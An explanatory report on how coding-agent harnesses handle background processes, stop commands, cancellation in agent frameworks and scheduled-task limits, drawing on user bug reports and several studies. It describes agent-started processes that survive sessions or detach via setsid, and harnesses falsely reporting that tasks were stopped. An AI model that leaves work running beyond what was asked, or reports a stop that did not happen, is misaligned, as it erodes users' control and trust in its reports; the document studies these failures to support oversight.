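Anthropic also says that Claude Code stops all its background tasks when it exits. On macOS and Linux, this includes processes that have detached from the task's shell with `setsid`, as daemons traditionally do. The next section covers how well stop commands work in tests.

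The tasks keep running if the user moves the conversation to the background instead of exiting. The user can return to the conversation later, and leaving it again doesn't stop it, even with `/exit` or by pressing Ctrl+C twice. Both actions end an ordinary session, so a user could easily believe that everything has stopped. The user has to type `/stop` to end a background session from inside it.

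### Tasks that need the server to stay up

An agent should shut down a test server when it finishes, but it should leave a server running if the user asked for one. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studied failures to leave the server running, using OpenAI's Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that a program grades automatically. In one task, the agent has to write and run a small server that stores values. A typical failed attempt wrote a working server, started it inside the agent's own shell session, stored the number 42, read it back and reported success. The server exited when the session ended, so nothing was listening when the grader ran.

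Agarwal and Jain added rules to the harness that send the model a short instruction at points where earlier attempts had gone wrong. Under the service rule, if the agent tries to finish after launching a server without detaching it and checking it afterwards, the harness gives the model another turn, with an instruction to launch the server in a new Unix session, redirect its input and output, and then test it from a separate, later command. A test chained to the launch command isn't enough, because it can succeed while the server still depends on the shell. In the storage task, the agent relaunched the server with `setsid -f` and passed all seven of the grader's tests.

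The difficulty was working out when to apply the rule. An early version fired on 82 of 178 trials because it treated any Python or Node.js script as a server launch, and agents run such scripts for all sorts of reasons. The revised rule has two requirements:

- The user's request has to describe a lasting service. The harness looks for a word such as "server", "daemon" or "endpoint" followed closely by one such as "running" or "reachable", or for a phrase such as "keep … running".
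- The agent has to have used a recognisable launch command. Examples are `nginx`, a script with "server" in its file name, or a command with a `--port` option.

This rule is much narrower, but it still only matches words. The published pattern matches `npm start` but not `npm run dev`. It would also match the request "start the server, run the tests and then shut it down", because "run" follows "server". The rule doesn't track shutdowns, so if the agent did exactly as asked, the harness could still send an instruction to launch the server again, which the model might ignore.

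Agarwal and Jain tested the revised rule on Terra, the middle of three GPT-5.6 models, in a randomised comparison of three conditions, with 12 attempts at service tasks in each. The agent passed 7 attempts with the rule, 4 without it, and 3 when the harness interrupted at the same moments with general advice to review the work. With the rule, the agent detached and then checked its server in all 12 attempts, so the instruction seems to have changed its behaviour, although 5 of those attempts still failed.

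The gains were larger for the other two models, which used an earlier, broader version of the rule. Sol, the strongest, went from 7 to 19 passes out of 21, and Luna, the weakest, from 11 to 19. No task got worse in either comparison. But there were only seven tasks, two of which the models already passed every time, and neither difference meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063 and 0.125). The gap of 7 to 4 on Terra could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and Jain are cofounders of the company that develops the rule software. The evidence is probably good enough to conclude that agents often lose a working server at the end of a task and that a specific reminder helps, but it is too limited to estimate the size of the benefit reliably.

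Pass rates also don't measure whether agents leave servers running unnecessarily. An agent that left a server running after every task could score well on these tests, because each test needs a service to be running at the end.

### Telling a wanted service from a forgotten one

Claude Code's cleanup looks for, among other things, the `setsid` command that kept the server running in the Terminal-Bench task. Both designs make sense, because the benchmark task asked for a server that would stay up, whereas a developer who closes Claude Code probably doesn't want yesterday's test server still occupying a port. The two processes look the same to the operating system, so a harness can't tell from the process list which one the user wants to keep running.

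Docker Agent ends every background job when the session ends. This is easy to understand and rarely leaves anything to clean up, but a user who wants a server to keep running afterward has to arrange it some other way.

In OpenClaw, the model can set `background: true` when it launches a command to run it as an independent service. The service keeps running after the user presses Stop and has no time limit by default. Resetting or deleting the session ends it, because nothing would manage it afterwards. An ordinary command that has moved to the background still belongs to the user's request, so Stop ends it. A session can have at most 16 independent services, and the whole Gateway can have 64. At the limit, a new service fails to start because OpenClaw never kills an older one to make room.

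OpenClaw also looks for services that nobody declared. If a command exits and leaves a process behind, for instance through `nohup` or `&`, OpenClaw gives that process an ID, reports it to the model and adds it to the list, where the model can kill it. On macOS, however, OpenClaw cannot detect a process that has left its command's process group, and that process keeps running even after the Gateway stops.

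The model can add `durable: true` for work that has to outlast the Gateway. OpenClaw then hands the process to `systemd` on Linux or `launchd` on macOS, so it survives a restart of the Gateway but not of the machine.

A declaration is better than guessing from file names, but it depends on the model judging correctly at launch. Pressing Stop will leave a test server running if the model marked it as independent, and will shut down a server that colleagues are using if the model failed to mark it. Agarwal and Jain point out that keeping services running makes an agent's actions more durable, so the consequences are more serious if the agent has misunderstood its goal.

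A correct label can go out of date even if the process itself doesn't change. For example, a server that the user wanted for Monday's demonstration may be forgotten by Friday. Claude Code's limit for unattended sessions deals with this by stopping the command and letting the model decide whether to restart it. This works well for a file watcher but much less well for a server with visitors, because the site is down while the model decides and stays down if the model doesn't restart it.

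Users are more likely to know which processes are still running if the harness reports them. When a one-shot run of OpenClaw's local agent ends, it leaves its declared services and any other leftover processes running, and prints the leftover ones in the terminal. Someone reading the terminal can then kill whatever they don't need, but there may be nobody reading it if cron started the run overnight.

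## Why do some processes keep running after the session ends or a stop is reported?

Some processes that an agent leaves running are meant to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, a background session in Claude Code keeps working after the user closes the agent view. Users also find processes that nobody meant to keep, often noticing them only because the computer has become slow. Sometimes a user or a model tries to stop a task and the harness reports success, but the program keeps running.

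### What users have found still running

Four test processes started by the agent in Cursor, a code editor, kept running after both the agent's session and Cursor itself had closed, according to a user's report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*. The agent had run the tests around May 21, 2026, on the user's new desktop computer, in WSL, which provides Linux inside Windows. The user later noticed that Cursor was sluggish and the fans were running at full speed. Each process had been using about 100% of a processor core for 19 to 25 hours or more. Cursor's terminal panel didn't show the processes because they had no terminal, and their parent was init. The user recognised them because their command lines matched what the agent had run, including a line that killed a hung test and immediately started another.

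Cursor's team replied that this was a known bug. Cursor runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and the sandbox's wrapper program can hang while starting. The agent then tries again, and nothing cleans up the earlier attempt. The team suggested switching to an older terminal tool that bypasses the sandbox. This should prevent the orphaned processes, but it also removes the sandbox's protection, so it is a poor choice if the agent works unattended.

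In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a user of a December 2025 version of Cursor described test processes that stayed in memory after many finished conversations. The team also called this a known issue. The tests ran under Vitest, a JavaScript test runner that can keep watching the source files and rerun the tests after each change. The user worked around the problem by writing a second command, `testOnce`, that runs the tests and exits, and telling the agent to use it. Because this command doesn't depend on the harness to end it, no test processes stayed behind after that.

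Tool servers, small programs that give the model extra tools such as database access, can build up faster than test runners. They usually do this through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B counted seven active servers and no orphans when Cursor started, seven orphans after one restart, and 42 after five. Seven per restart would make 35, so one restart may have gone uncounted. Cursor's team also confirmed this bug.

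A user of Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, found 1,706 leftover processes from a MongoDB tool server after about 11 days of normal use. These probably came from about 570 servers, not the 1,706 counted in the user's report, *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, because each server ran as a chain of three processes and the search command matched all three. When the user killed all the orphaned tool servers, swap use (disk space that stands in for memory) fell by about 28 GB. Four other tool servers had also left processes running, but these used only 2 to 3 MB each and the user hadn't noticed them.

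*Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes almost the reverse problem, reported by another Antigravity user. The tests finished and printed "49 passed in 10.45s", but Antigravity still listed the task as running. The Stop button did nothing, and processes named `log` kept using the processor until the user force-quit them. The problem occurred with three different models, so the user suspected the harness. The user also pointed out that an agent may start duplicates of tasks that still look active.

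We can't tell from these reports how common the problem is, because people whose computers are fine don't post about it and each count comes from one machine. But Cursor's team accepted three of the faults as known bugs, so those three were not just user mistakes.

### How a process escapes the cleanup

A process can outlive its parent, so an agent's command keeps running after the session ends if nothing sent it a fatal signal or if the signal went to a different process.

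A harness can send signals only while it is running. If it crashes or the system ends it with `SIGKILL`, its cleanup code never runs. Reloading an editor window can have the same effect, because the editor discards the component that started the processes. In *Reload Window does not terminate extension child processes (Claude Code hangs)*, a Cursor user found up to three orphaned Claude Code processes after such reloads, together using about 3.3 GB of memory. These orphans were copies of the harness itself, and the new copy couldn't set up its connection and hung without showing an input field.

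A run can also leave a process behind if it dies during startup. Joshi describes one that took its lock file (a marker that keeps a second copy from starting) and died before installing its signal handler. The lock file remained, and the command the run had started kept running.

**The stop signal may reach only the shell.** The harness may have recorded the process ID of the shell instead of the command that the shell started. When the user presses Stop, the harness signals the shell, which exits without passing the signal on, and the command keeps running. The harness reports success because the process it recorded has ended.

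*fix(terminal): kill entire process group on Stop* (awschmeder, 2026) addresses this fault in Zoo Code, another coding tool, where Stop ended the shell but a command such as `sleep 30` kept running. The Antigravity user traced the leftover tool servers to a similar chain, in which a shell started a package runner, which then started the server. The user also reported that Antigravity sent no signal to the process group when a conversation ended.

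A user can check for this in about a minute. *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* describes asking Cursor's agent to run `sleep 300`, finding it in the process tree under Cursor, pressing Stop, and checking the tree again. The reporter found `sleep` still running, now under `systemd`. The reporter was worried about builds, because if an agent starts a second build while the first is still running, both can write to the same folder.

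**A command may have detached itself.** Under Agarwal and Jain's rule, agents should use `setsid` to launch servers that should stay up. `setsid` also puts the process in a new process group, so a signal sent to the old group doesn't reach it. The user wants this for a lasting server, but it causes trouble if the agent launches a quick test the same way.

**The harness may lose its record of the task.** Most cleanup code works through the harness's list of tasks. If an entry disappears while its process is still running, that code will skip the process. If the process ends but its entry stays, the user sees a task that nobody can stop, which may be what happened to the Antigravity user's tests.

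### Three coding agents stop a task by its ID

User reports rarely separate these causes, because the session is over by the time someone looks. In a controlled test, a researcher can start a known process, stop it through the agent's own tool and check what is left. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Ring-0 by Default*, a wider comparison of coding agents with operating systems. They looked in current agents for counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections such as resource limits. They then ran 13 experiments on 25 of the mechanisms, mainly where the documentation didn't make clear whether code or only a written instruction enforced a limit.

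The experiments covered three command-line agents at fixed versions: Claude Code 2.1.289, OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and process list) with no internet access. The agents ran headless, meaning they had no interactive interface and received the task on the command line. Afterwards, the researchers inspected the container's process table, its files and the saved session instead of relying on what the tools had printed. That output could be wrong, since one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run.

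Even a check of the process table can give the wrong result. Li and colleagues had to identify the target process by a marker in its command line, because the most recent process was often one of the agent's own. Timing also mattered, because a scan run after the agent exits misses any process that the agent cleans up as it exits.

The twelfth experiment, E12, tested whether each agent could stop a task by its ID. A script took the model's place and issued the agent's own tool calls, so whether a model accepts being stopped played no part. There were five runs per agent, and each agent behaved the same way every time:

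| Agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | The TaskStop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running under init |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | The agent sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session, and the task stopped |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | The agent could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its IDs referred to the wrapper shell |

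The Claude Code result is the most troubling of the three because a model that receives a success message has no reason to try to stop the process again, and the process no longer appears in the task list. To find it, someone would have to search the operating system's process table and recognise it.

Codex CLI's method probably works because Ctrl-C makes the terminal send a signal to the foreground process group, which includes both the command and the shell in front of it. Under ordinary Unix rules, the signal should not reach anything the shell has moved to the background, and a program can catch or ignore it. A model in Gemini CLI could run `kill` through the shell, but using an ID from the list would kill the wrapper and probably orphan the command.

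Li and colleagues' stop test did not involve GPT-6.1 Sol, the model in their other experiments, so their use of a single model matters little here. For the same reason, the test can't show how often models use these stop tools or notice that one has failed. Five runs is a small sample, and the researchers' 95% interval for five out of five reaches down to 57%, but scripted runs are close to deterministic, so more repeats would add little. The larger limits are that they tested only one version of each product, in Linux containers, and without the interactive interface, where a Stop button may run different code.

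Li and colleagues note that Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave background processes behind, but according to Anthropic's documentation in December 2026, Claude Code ends its background tasks on exit, including detached ones. The documentation may describe a later release than 2.1.289, or the exit cleanup may miss a task that TaskStop has already removed from the list. Li and colleagues have told the vendors about the behaviour, so a newer version may behave differently.

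### Effects that land after a cancellation or a timeout

The process that kept running after TaskStop was at least visible in the process table. A thread, which is a line of execution inside a process, can also keep running after a stop. It isn't a separate process, so no signal can kill it without killing the whole program. This matters most for agents built with a framework, a code library that supplies the model loop, the tools and functions such as cancellation.

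*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks against a four-clause contract. The contract covers effects, such as a sent email or a captured payment. An effect counts as executed once the tool can no longer take it back.

- **Approval:** while a run is paused for a person's decision, no effect that needs approval executes.
- **Rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never executes.
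- **Resumption:** each effect executes at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** after the caller has seen the run stop, no further effect of that run lands.

None of the six frameworks met the whole contract. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in each the pause stopped only its own branch. Any other action the agent had started in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with four live models on three tasks chosen to provoke the fault. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph also repeated an effect when a run resumed.

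To test the cancellation clause, Khan wrote very small programs with no model in them. In each program, a tool starts, works for a while, and then adds a line to a log, which stands in for an email or a payment. The program cancels the run partway through or lets a deadline pass. If the line appears after the caller has received the cancellation or timeout, the framework has violated the clause.

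| Framework | Cancelled while the tool runs on a worker thread | Cancelled while a purely asynchronous tool runs | Deadline passes while the tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Effect lands | No effect | Effect lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Effect lands | No result given | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Effect lands | No effect | Effect lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Effect lands | No effect | No late effect; it rejects timeouts on synchronous tools |
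| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Effect lands | No result given | Effect lands, and only then does the caller see the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Effect lands | Effect lands |

The two cancellation columns differ because Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool but not a worker thread. An asynchronous tool is a function that can pause, for example while it waits for a mail server. To cancel it, Python raises an error inside the function at a point where it is waiting, and the function normally ends there without sending the email. An ordinary blocking tool has no such points and would freeze the rest of the program if it ran in the same thread, so the framework runs it in a worker thread and waits for that thread to finish. Cancelling the run ends the wait but does not stop the worker thread, which still sends the email a few seconds after the caller learns that the run is over.

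A developer could therefore break cancellation by replacing an asynchronous email library with a blocking one, and the user would see no difference on screen. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code has this problem, because the language has no general way to interrupt a promise (its term for a pending result). LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect.

The frameworks differ more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a run in the versions that Khan tested, so the surrounding program set the deadline, and the work continued past it. CrewAI kept the caller waiting until the late work had finished and then reported a timeout. In either case, a caller who retries after the timeout may repeat the effect. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its timeout to be used on a synchronous tool, which is inconvenient for developers but better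 than offering a timeout that doesn't work.

Developers often suggest using a more durable engine, so Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal prevented repeated effects, but a blocking task still finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation or after its deadline had passed. The same task stopped cleanly on cancellation if it regularly sent Temporal heartbeats (reports that it was still alive, unrelated to OpenClaw's heartbeats), because Temporal delivers cancellations through them. Temporal documents this behavior, so Khan doesn't count it as a broken promise.

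These tests show what the frameworks allow, but not how often processes keep running in practice. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports of broken stops, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not respond to the cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after being cancelled or timing out. The search covered only the six frameworks' public issue trackers, so 13 is a minimum, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many runs people cancel.

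The contract is also partly Khan's interpretation of names like "cancel", and the maintainers may have intended some of these behaviours. Still, a person who cancels a payment run presumably expects no payment afterwards. The damage is usually smaller than with an orphaned process, because a worker thread typically completes one call and then ends, while a forgotten script can repeat its effect every minute for weeks.

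### Ending every process that a command started

The simplest fix for the wrapper problem is for the harness to start each command in its own process group and stop it by signaling the whole group. OpenDev already does this, as does awschmeder's change to Zoo Code, and the Antigravity user recommends it for tool servers. That user also suggests putting `exec` before the command, which removes one wrapper by making the shell replace itself with the command.

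A signal sent to a process group misses any process that has moved to another group, for example through `setsid`, and the harness must still be running to send it. Node.js harnesses usually create the group with the `detached` option, which also takes the command out of the terminal's Unix session, so the command no longer receives the hang-up signal when the terminal closes. If the harness then crashes, the command may be more likely to keep running than it would have been without `detached`.

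To cover crashes, the Antigravity user proposes a reaper, a background check that periodically kills tool servers with no active conversation. This would have caught the 1,706 leftover processes long before the eleventh day. But without a reliable list of active conversations, the reaper will kill servers that are still in use.

On Linux, a control group, or cgroup, is harder to escape. The kernel puts each new process in the same cgroup as its parent, and `setsid` doesn't change that. A harness that gives each command its own cgroup can have the kernel kill everything in it, including wrappers, helpers and detached servers. *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* asks Cursor to do this.

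Cgroups also have limits. macOS doesn't have them, and a process with enough permission can move itself to another cgroup. A cgroup doesn't cover work that the agent hands to a separate service. If the agent adds a line to the user's crontab, cron starts the command later as its own child, outside the agent's cgroup. A container started through Docker also runs outside it. If the user wants a service to keep running, the harness would have to start it in a different cgroup.

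A harness can go further and run the whole session in a container. When the container's first process ends, the kernel kills every other process inside, which ends the session cleanly but doesn't help stop a single task. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was running in a container, and the process that TaskStop missed kept running under the container's init. The container's first process also has to collect the exit status of any orphans it adopts once they die, or their entries will pile up in the process table.

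Li and colleagues ask for a task ID that covers a process and all its descendants, and for a stop that the harness verifies. Verification seems easier to add. After sending the signal, the harness would look for the processes and report success only if they were gone. Claude Code could then have reported to the model that the task was still running, even without a better way of killing the processes.

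### Refusing effects after a cancellation

Killing processes doesn't help with a worker thread, because the thread shares a process with the rest of the agent. Khan's repair, a program called SoundGate, lets the thread run but blocks its effects. SoundGate runs outside the framework, and each tool must request permission from it just before any consequential action. The request identifies the run and includes a stable key for the effect, such as "refund for order 311".

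SoundGate first checks whether someone has cancelled the run, and if so it blocks the effect. It also blocks any effect that it has already released or that a person has rejected. It holds an effect that needs approval until the decision, and releases any other effect. Suppose a user cancels a run while a thread is preparing an email. The application passes the cancellation to SoundGate, but the thread keeps running and wastes some computing time finishing its preparation. When the thread tries to send the email, SoundGate blocks it.

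With the gate in place, Khan found that none of the measured faults got through on any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live-model runs that had leaked 215 effects leaked none. Each write took about a millisecond longer. Khan also checked the core logic with formal verification tools and found two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. These results all come from Khan, who designed the gate, but the code and tests are available for others to run.

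The guarantee covers only tools that send their effects through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its effects bypass SoundGate. Khan therefore adds an operating-system rule that lets the tool's process connect only to SoundGate, so an unconnected tool gets a network error instead. Effects that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need further restrictions. SoundGate also can't recall an effect released just before the cancellation, and it doesn't stop a program from computing, so the four test runners in the Cursor report would have kept their processor cores just as busy.

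The approach probably suits agents with specific tools, such as one that issues refunds, better than coding agents with an open shell. A shell tool would need SoundGate's permission only once, to run a script. If the script restarts a web server every minute, those restarts don't pass through SoundGate, and cancelling the run wouldn't stop them. The network rule would block the script's outside connections both before and after the cancellation, so a script that needed them would never have worked.

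### What a harness should guarantee when someone presses Stop

A stop involves more than running commands. There may be a model request in progress, a question waiting for the user, or a helper agent at work. Joshi's card S2 sets out what should hold for all of these, in five clauses:

- After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and the harness creates no new model request.
- The harness withdraws every open approval request from that turn.
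- Helper agents stop, and report who stopped them.
- The harness later tells the model only what is true about the stop.
- The program runs its closing steps and exits with the correct status code.

The first three passed the tests in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, but the last two failed in its one-shot mode. In each of three attempts, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, and Crewroom immediately recorded the result as "aborted before completion". The command still ran to the end and completed its side effect. Crewroom waited for it to finish, then exited with status 0, the code for success. In another test, Joshi killed the engine while a command was running, and the command stopped too, all three times.

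A false report can lead the model to repeat a command, so the card recommends different messages for a call that never ran and one that started but didn't finish. It also warns that when a stop closes an open approval request, the harness may report this to the model as "denied, do not retry", even though the user only wanted to pause.

Many of these faults depend on timing, so the card's test stops the agent at six points, such as halfway through a reply, during a tool call and during the wait before a retry. Joshi suggests repeating the trickiest cases thirty times. Even so, one of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi did not find the cause.

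The test ends by checking that no child process is still alive. This check could miss the process in the Claude Code experiment, because an orphaned process adopted by init is no longer the harness's child. Searching process command lines for a marker, as Li and colleagues did, would find it.

The card allows background work to continue after a stop if the harness reports this to the model, which makes sense for a server the user wants to keep running. The card is a specification with tests and leaves the method of killing processes to the developer, who would still need process groups or cgroups.

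Restarting the harness can also undo a stop. Harnesses that recover from crashes may leave a marker on disk so that the next start continues the unfinished turn. Joshi believes, but has not fully tested, that such a marker can survive a deliberate stop, causing the harness to resume work the user had ended. To prevent this, the harness would have to clear the marker or record the stop on disk.

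## What limits do platforms set on scheduled work, and what do they show the owner?

A stop command only helps if someone remembers that the task exists. Suppose a developer sets up an hourly check on Monday, fixes the problem on Tuesday and forgets about the check. The platform's limits may end it. Otherwise, the developer has to notice it in a task list, a notification or a bill.

### Caps, intervals and expiry

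Anthropic and OpenAI publish limits for Claude Code and ChatGPT. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the limits for Spark, an assistant that works with a user's email, calendar and files. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) and Cursor's *Automations* cover agents that work on code in the cloud. In the table, "none given" means the vendor doesn't publish a limit, though it may still enforce one.

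| Scheduler | Active tasks | Shortest interval | Expiry | What pauses or stops it automatically | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session task (November 2026) | 50 per session | 1 minute | 7 days for recurring tasks | The session closing | An open session |
| Claude desktop local task (November 2026) | None given | 1 hour in the form; shorter if Claude sets it | None given | None given | A machine that is awake, with the app open |
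| ChatGPT task (November 2026) | 3 to 15, by plan | 1 hour on eligible paid plans; 1 day on free accounts | No general expiry | Inactivity, a pending approval, or the loss of its chat | An account and a chat |
| Gemini Spark schedule (July 2026) | 50, with at most 15 tasks running at once | 1 hour | None given | Spark being off, or the end of the Ultra subscription | An account and a task thread |
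| Copilot cloud automation (June 2026) | None given | 1 hour | None given | None given | An account and one repository |
| Cursor automation (November 2026) | None given | None given | None given | The loss of its service account, if it uses one | A user's account or a service account |

The number of active tasks multiplied by the number of times each can run per day gives the maximum number of daily runs. An expiry also limits the total number of runs, which otherwise keeps growing for as long as the task exists.

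For a forgotten task, an expiry matters much more than a cap on the number of tasks. An hourly Claude Code task expires after seven days, or about 168 runs, so fifty of them in one session would run about 8,400 times in total. A ChatGPT user on the Pro plan can have only 15 active tasks, which make 360 runs a day if all are hourly. But ChatGPT's tasks have no general expiry, so they pass 8,400 runs on the 24th day and reach about 131,000 after a year.

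The other ChatGPT plans allow fewer runs. OpenAI limits Free and Go accounts to 3 active tasks, Plus to 5, Business and Edu to 10, and Enterprise to 15, the same as Pro. Hourly tasks would therefore make at most 120 runs a day on Plus and 240 on Business. A free account can run each task only once a day, so it gets at most 3 runs a day.

Claude Code's cap of 50 scheduled tasks is harder to convert into an amount of work. At the one-minute minimum interval, 50 tasks would fall due 504,000 times in the week before they expire. But a session handles one turn at a time and doesn't make up every run it misses, so if each turn takes a minute, it can finish at most about 10,000 runs in that week. The cap therefore probably does little to limit a busy session. It also applies to each session separately, so a user who reaches it can open another.

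OpenAI directly limits runs of event-triggered tasks to 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks of this type. The daily limit is 24 times the hourly limit, so it adds no further restriction. If event-triggered tasks count toward the 15-task limit, a Pro user could have 14 hourly tasks and one email-triggered task, for a maximum of 336 + 720 = 1,056 runs a day.

Gemini Spark's 50 schedules could produce 1,200 runs a day if they were all hourly, but Google skips a scheduled run if 15 tasks are already running or the user has reached the plan's usage limit. If all 50 schedules fell due at 9 a.m., up to 35 runs could be skipped. Google describes start times as approximate, so the runs may be spread out enough to avoid some of these skips.

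9to5Google reported in June 2025 that Gemini's older scheduled actions feature allowed 10 active actions. Spark has a higher limit but requires an expensive subscription, so Google may not have raised its limits for everyone.

The minimum interval between runs affects how quickly a task can detect a change and how much it costs. If a site goes down just after an hourly check, the outage may go undetected for almost an hour. Google advises against using Spark's monitors for anything time-critical, such as buying tickets as soon as they go on sale. Redpanda, whose platform runs agents for companies, allows intervals as short as 15 minutes and up to 10 schedules per agent, for a maximum of 960 runs per agent a day.

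According to Anthropic, the form in Claude's desktop app rejects custom schedules that run more than once an hour, but a user can schedule more frequent runs by asking Claude, for example, to run the tests every 30 minutes. In April 2026, Anthropic listed one minute as the minimum interval for desktop tasks. If that still holds for tasks that Claude creates, one request could start 1,440 runs a day, compared with at most 24 through the form.

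GitHub doesn't publish a cap or an expiry for Copilot automations, but it bills the creator for the tokens each run uses. An hourly automation runs 720 times in a 30-day month, and a creator who has forgotten about it may not remember until the bill arrives.

### How the seven-day expiry works

In Claude Code, recurring tasks, including self-paced loops, expire seven days after they are created, whether or not they are still useful. An expiring task runs one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic's stated reason is that the expiry "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run".

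When Claude Code's local scheduled tasks launched in March 2026, they deleted themselves after three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. The cap was already 50 tasks per session. The longer, seven-day expiry raised the number of runs an hourly task can make from about 72 to 168.

A seven-day expiry is long enough for watching a deployment or a pull request. But a weekly report might run only once or twice, and a task set for the first of the month would usually expire before it was due. For work that should last longer, Anthropic suggests cancelling and recreating the task before it expires, or using a cloud or desktop task instead.

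A scheduler can also limit the number of runs. In Hermes, a job can end when its repeat count runs out, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. With a count of 24, an hourly job ends after a day and a daily job after more than three weeks, though the two may cost about the same. A repeat count therefore gives an owner good control over spending but only loose control over how long the job lasts.

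### Pausing tasks that nobody uses

ChatGPT can pause a task without deleting its instructions or schedule. It isn't clear exactly what triggers the pause. OpenAI says inactive tasks may pause, whereas The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* says tasks pause if the user goes inactive. Neither specifies how many days of inactivity lead to a pause.

The difference matters for someone who uses ChatGPT every day but has forgotten one hourly task. The task will keep running if the rule is based on the user's overall activity, but ChatGPT may pause it if the rule is based on the task itself. In that case, ChatGPT needs a way to tell a forgotten task from one that is monitoring for a rare event.

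ChatGPT also pauses a task when the user archives or deletes its chat. In Gemini Spark, deleting the task thread also deletes its schedules. A user tidying up old conversations could switch off a useful task by accident, though in ChatGPT they can still find and resume it.

Turning Spark off pauses its schedules. So does leaving the Ultra subscription, but tasks already in progress then run to the end.

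Claude Code's supervisor shuts down a background session's process to free memory if the session has finished its work and nobody has opened it for about an hour. According to Anthropic, a session with a pending scheduled task counts as working, so its process keeps running. A background loop can therefore keep its own session alive until the seven-day expiry.

### What the owner can look up

ChatGPT got its Scheduled page in June 2026, about 17 months after it introduced scheduled tasks, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Bonifacic, who covers technology for Engadget, had not known that ChatGPT could schedule tasks. The page lists a user's current tasks with their results and schedules, and the user can pause, resume, edit or delete them. An export of the user's personal data doesn't include the tasks.

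Gemini Spark has a page with sections for ongoing, paused and completed schedules. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can run a task immediately, edit it, pause it or delete it from the Scheduled tab in Task Hub, according to Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat*, as it stood in December 2026. Results appear among the user's chats in bold with an icon.

An owner needs a run history to see whether scheduled tasks ran, because a list of tasks doesn't show this. The history in Claude's desktop app is particularly useful because it includes skipped runs, so the owner can tell a task that found nothing from one that never started. Hovering over a skipped run shows whether the computer was asleep, the previous run was still going, or other scheduled tasks were already running.

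Redpanda restates a cron expression in plain language and shows when it will next run, so an owner who has confused the day-of-month and day-of-week fields can see the error before saving. Claude Code also shows next-run times.

Even a complete history can be hard to interpret if one piece of work extends over several runs. Cursor warns developers that an automation may start another run on the same agent after a run has the status "FINISHED", so a script that relies on that status may report too early that the agent is done. The API doesn't mark which run is the last. Cursor suggests checking for new runs for ten minutes after the latest one and then stopping, but notes that another could still start later.

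### Runs that report nothing

Most products post no update when a run finds nothing new, although the run can still count towards the owner's usage. Fifteen hourly ChatGPT tasks could run a total of 10,800 times in a 30-day month without posting an update. OpenAI advises users to pause tasks they no longer need or to run tasks less often.

Codex puts automation runs with findings in an inbox called Triage and archives the others, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. The owner can change the filter to show every run. This seems a good arrangement, as long as the owner remembers to check.

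Claude Code's agent view also sends fewer notifications for scheduled work. While the view is open, it normally notifies the user when a background session needs input, finishes or fails. For sessions that run on a schedule, such as loops, it notifies the user only when the session needs input. The user gets no notification when a loop fails, although the session's row still shows its latest status.

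An earlier version of OpenClaw kept a shared record of detached work, including every cron run, helper agent and background coding session. Cron runs were silent by default, but the owner could list them with one command, and OpenClaw kept records of finished work for seven days. OpenClaw has since removed this shared record. According to OpenClaw, owners now check scheduled work in the automation run history and other background work in the part of the program that runs it. An owner probably has to look in more places than before to see everything the agent is doing.

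### What administrators can see and switch off

In a company, the person responsible for an agent's activity is often not the person who scheduled it. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces must turn on event-triggered tasks before members can create any. GitHub requires administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts to enable Copilot's cloud agent before their users can create automations. OpenAI includes scheduled tasks in its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of what employees do in ChatGPT. The API leaves out shared task links and the copies of instructions saved in them.

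Cursor lets team administrators view and disable a member's private automation. However, the audit log on Enterprise plans records changes only to automations that members have shared with the team. If an employee creates a private automation and deletes it a month later, the log won't contain either event. Deletion is permanent, so an administrator could have seen the automation only during that month.

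Disabling a scheduling feature doesn't always stop the tasks already scheduled. In Claude Code, the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` disables the session scheduler and stops existing tasks from firing. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a policy setting controlled scheduled prompts until August 2026. When an administrator used it to disable the feature, users could no longer see or manage their prompts, but the prompts kept running until their schedules finished, according to Microsoft. Users therefore lost their easiest way to stop the prompts.

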